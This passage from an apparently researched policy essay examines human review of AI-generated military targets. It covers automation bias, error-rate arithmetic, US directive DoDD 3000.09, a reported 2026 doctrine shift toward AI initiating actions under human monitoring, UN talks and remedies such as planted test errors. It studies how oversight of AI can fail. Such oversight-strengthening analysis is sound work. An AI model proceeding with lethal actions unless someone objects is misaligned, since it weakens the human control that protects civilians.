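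To keep wrong strikes at two a year, the share of proposals that end in one would have to fall from 1.8% to about 0.01%. Halving both the software's error rate and the reviewers' would still leave about 80 a year.

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also argue that software that supplies targets much faster erodes a principle of restraint underlying the law of war, even without errors. The law doesn't oblige anyone to attack every lawful target, and armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and strike everything the law allowed. The software removes part of that last limit, so practice moves closer to the most destruction the law permits.

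Suppose commanders expect each strike to kill one civilian, and correctly judge that this is not excessive for the military gain. At that rate, 100 strikes kill 100 civilians, and 18,250 strikes kill 18,250. A perfect reviewer would approve every strike, because the reviewer judges only whether each target is lawful. Whether to attack so many targets is for a commander or government to decide, and checking individual recommendations more carefully won't settle it.

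Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not as an empirical finding. He also leaves open whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would attack as many targets as their staffs could find. A longer target list doesn't always mean more attacks. A force with munitions for 2,000 strikes a year could use a list of 18,250 targets to choose the ones that endanger the fewest civilians. The argument is strongest for a force with plenty of munitions and little wish to hold back.

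Shereshevsky and Shany discuss a stricter test of proportionality as one remedy. The law could presume a software-assisted strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The rule would also depend on how the force found the target, so an army could try to avoid it by having an analyst write up the software's suggestion as their own.

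### What the American rules cover

The main US policy on lethal autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The January 2023 version requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems. It therefore applies to a missile that chooses between two lorries, but not to software that ranks 2,000 lorries for an officer to approve. They argue that such software has escaped scrutiny because officials presume that it leaves human judgement intact, an assumption that needs testing.

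One proposal is for the Pentagon to add decision-support systems to the directive. The Pentagon would then have to name one accountable person for each engagement, keep readable records of the software's reasoning, and have operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. If the review took ten minutes at each of the six steps, 50 targets a day would need 50 hours of work, or six to seven people on full shifts. A large headquarters could spare that many people, but the extra hour per target could rule out many attacks on moving targets.

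The directive's future wording is uncertain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and called for yearly reviews. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) warned the secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would limit the danger if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The deadline fell in early September, and the limits described here are those of the 2023 text.

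The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters saw the document, which is unclassified but not public. It describes a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

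Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes in an hour, ten of them wrong, and the reviewing officer can check only 30. If each strike needs approval and the officer insists on checking first, the other 70 wait. If the software proceeds unless someone objects, the other 70 go ahead, including about seven wrong ones. Monitoring also changes the typical mistake from a commission error to an omission error, and military experiments on targeting have hardly studied omission errors.

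Applying rules also takes staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a force can't estimate *e* or *f* without monitoring.

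### International rules and the 2026 talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says states should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. That includes an officer who approves an AI system's recommendation. But the declaration isn't legally binding.

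Other official phrases differ more in tone than in practical guidance. The Cove's article compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", which campaigners regard as a stronger standard. None of these phrases specifies how long an officer should spend on each case or when to stop for the day.

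UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A provisional text from May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues also quote, included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

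*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reported that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

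Even a binding treaty might do little about hasty approval. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the talks concern weapons that attack without human intervention. A strike that an officer approves after 20 seconds does involve a human. If the law depends on whether a person intervenes, a state could comply by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. The experts could close this gap by defining what a reviewer must be able to see and do.

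European civilian law recognises automation bias but does little about its causes. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that awareness isn't enough, because the bias also comes from the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. The Act places this duty on the supplier, although the over-reliance happens in the organisation that uses the system. Armed forces are better placed to address both the design and the conditions of use, since they set the requirements for their software and run the shifts.

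### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Military test |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives | Indirect: cadets did better than civilians |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Reduced over-reliance when people planned meals | No comparison: cadets and civilians all answered first |
| Independent verification | Best-supported approach in a review of research on automation bias | Partial: Israeli personnel received more detailed information |
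| Planted errors | People made more errors with constantly accurate aids than with uneven ones | None known |
| Limits on cases per shift | Students' accuracy fell during a two-hour drone task | None known |
| Refusal without penalty | Having to justify decisions reduced errors in a flight simulator | None known |
| Rest and psychological care | Sleepless service members became worse judges of their own accuracy | Sleep loss tested, but not rest or care as a remedy |

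The West Point comparison is encouraging, but nobody assigned cadets to receive the training or go without it. Kahn and colleagues also found that, on balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the young civilians agreed. Yet beliefs about AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice, so a course that only makes officers warier of AI may not change what they do. Training them to recognise particular errors, with feedback on real cases, seems more promising.

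Kahn argues that armed forces could become better than companies at managing these risks, because they control how their people train and work. That control can also do harm, as when the US Army trained Patriot crews to trust their system.

Asking officers for a judgement before showing them the software's answer at least records what they thought independently. Most participants in the drone task still deferred to the software, though. An independent judgement is also harder to get when the software found the target, because an officer who opens a file on a house already knows that something flagged it. One solution would be to mix flagged houses with ordinary ones and ask what each building is. That would take extra time, but it would also show how often officers identify an unsuspected house as a rocket store.

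Independent verification is the best-supported remedy, but the published summaries of the closest military test, the Israeli experiment, don't report fewer wrong approvals.

The Cove's article suggests five questions for the legal officer. The first, a good one, is whether the target is lawful on evidence the force holds independently of the AI. But in the article's own scenario, the officer has 30 seconds to advise, or six seconds per question. The officer could use the list to notice that independent evidence is missing, but would not have time to get any.

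The article also proposes a second reviewer for riskier strikes. If two reviewers each approve 18% of wrong recommendations and their mistakes are independent, both will approve about three of every 100 wrong recommendations. If each also refuses 10% of right ones and either can block a strike, together they block 171 of 900 right recommendations, compared with 90 for a single reviewer. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer reads the same summary or knows that a colleague has already agreed. Crews of two did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight simulator, so the second reviewer probably needs to see different evidence from the first.

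Some targeting experts quoted by Bloomberg hope that more automation could help, for example by checking each target against public maps. Fatigue wouldn't affect such a check, and it might catch something the original intelligence may have missed, such as a school listed at the coordinates of a supposed barracks. But the check would be wrong wherever the public map is out of date.

An armed force could add recommendations it knows to be wrong to the queue and count how many its reviewers approve. If they approved 18 of 100, the true approval rate for wrong recommendations would probably lie between 12% and 27%, which is precise enough to show whether review works at all. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. An officer who handles 50 cases a day from software that is right 99% of the time sees about one real error every two days. Two planted errors a day would raise that to about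 five errors every two days.

The obvious danger is that a unit fires on a planted target. Officers might also dismiss a real problem as another test. The safest place to begin would be an exercise such as Scarlet Dragon or DASH, where nobody is under attack. The force would need to repeat the measurement after major software updates, since *f* may change along with the kinds of mistake the software makes. The Cove's article similarly argues for repeating a system's legal review when its underlying model changes.

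Commanders could limit how many cases each officer reviews. At ten minutes a case, an officer can review at most 48 cases in eight hours, and fewer with breaks. Nobody has shown what the limit should be for targeting staff. Of these remedies, only a cap directly addresses Shereshevsky and Shany's worry about volume, because it would also slow the flow of approved strikes. It would no longer limit volume if commanders added reviewers or if the software could proceed without approval.

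A force can easily promise officers that they won't be penalized for refusing a strike, but they will watch what happens to the first colleague who refuses a real target. Outsiders can test the review process by comparing the refusal rate with the software's error rate, and a force could publish both without revealing any target. Suppose the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and reviewers refuse only ten. Even if all ten refusals were correct, the reviewers would have approved 90 wrong recommendations. A refusal rate far below the error rate can therefore prove that review isn't working, but a higher one wouldn't prove that it is, since officers could be refusing the wrong cases.

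After a night without sleep, the service members in the sonar experiment were worse at judging when they were right, so a tired targeting officer may fail to ask for help with the cases that need it. Rest should reduce this problem, though no one has measured how many wrong strikes a roster that allows more sleep would prevent.

The evidence on psychological care comes from surveys of drone crews, and those surveys didn't measure how accurate the crews' decisions were. Armed forces owe this care to the people who approve strikes, whether or not it helps them catch more mistakes. It should be confidential enough that an officer can admit doubts about past targets without losing their job.
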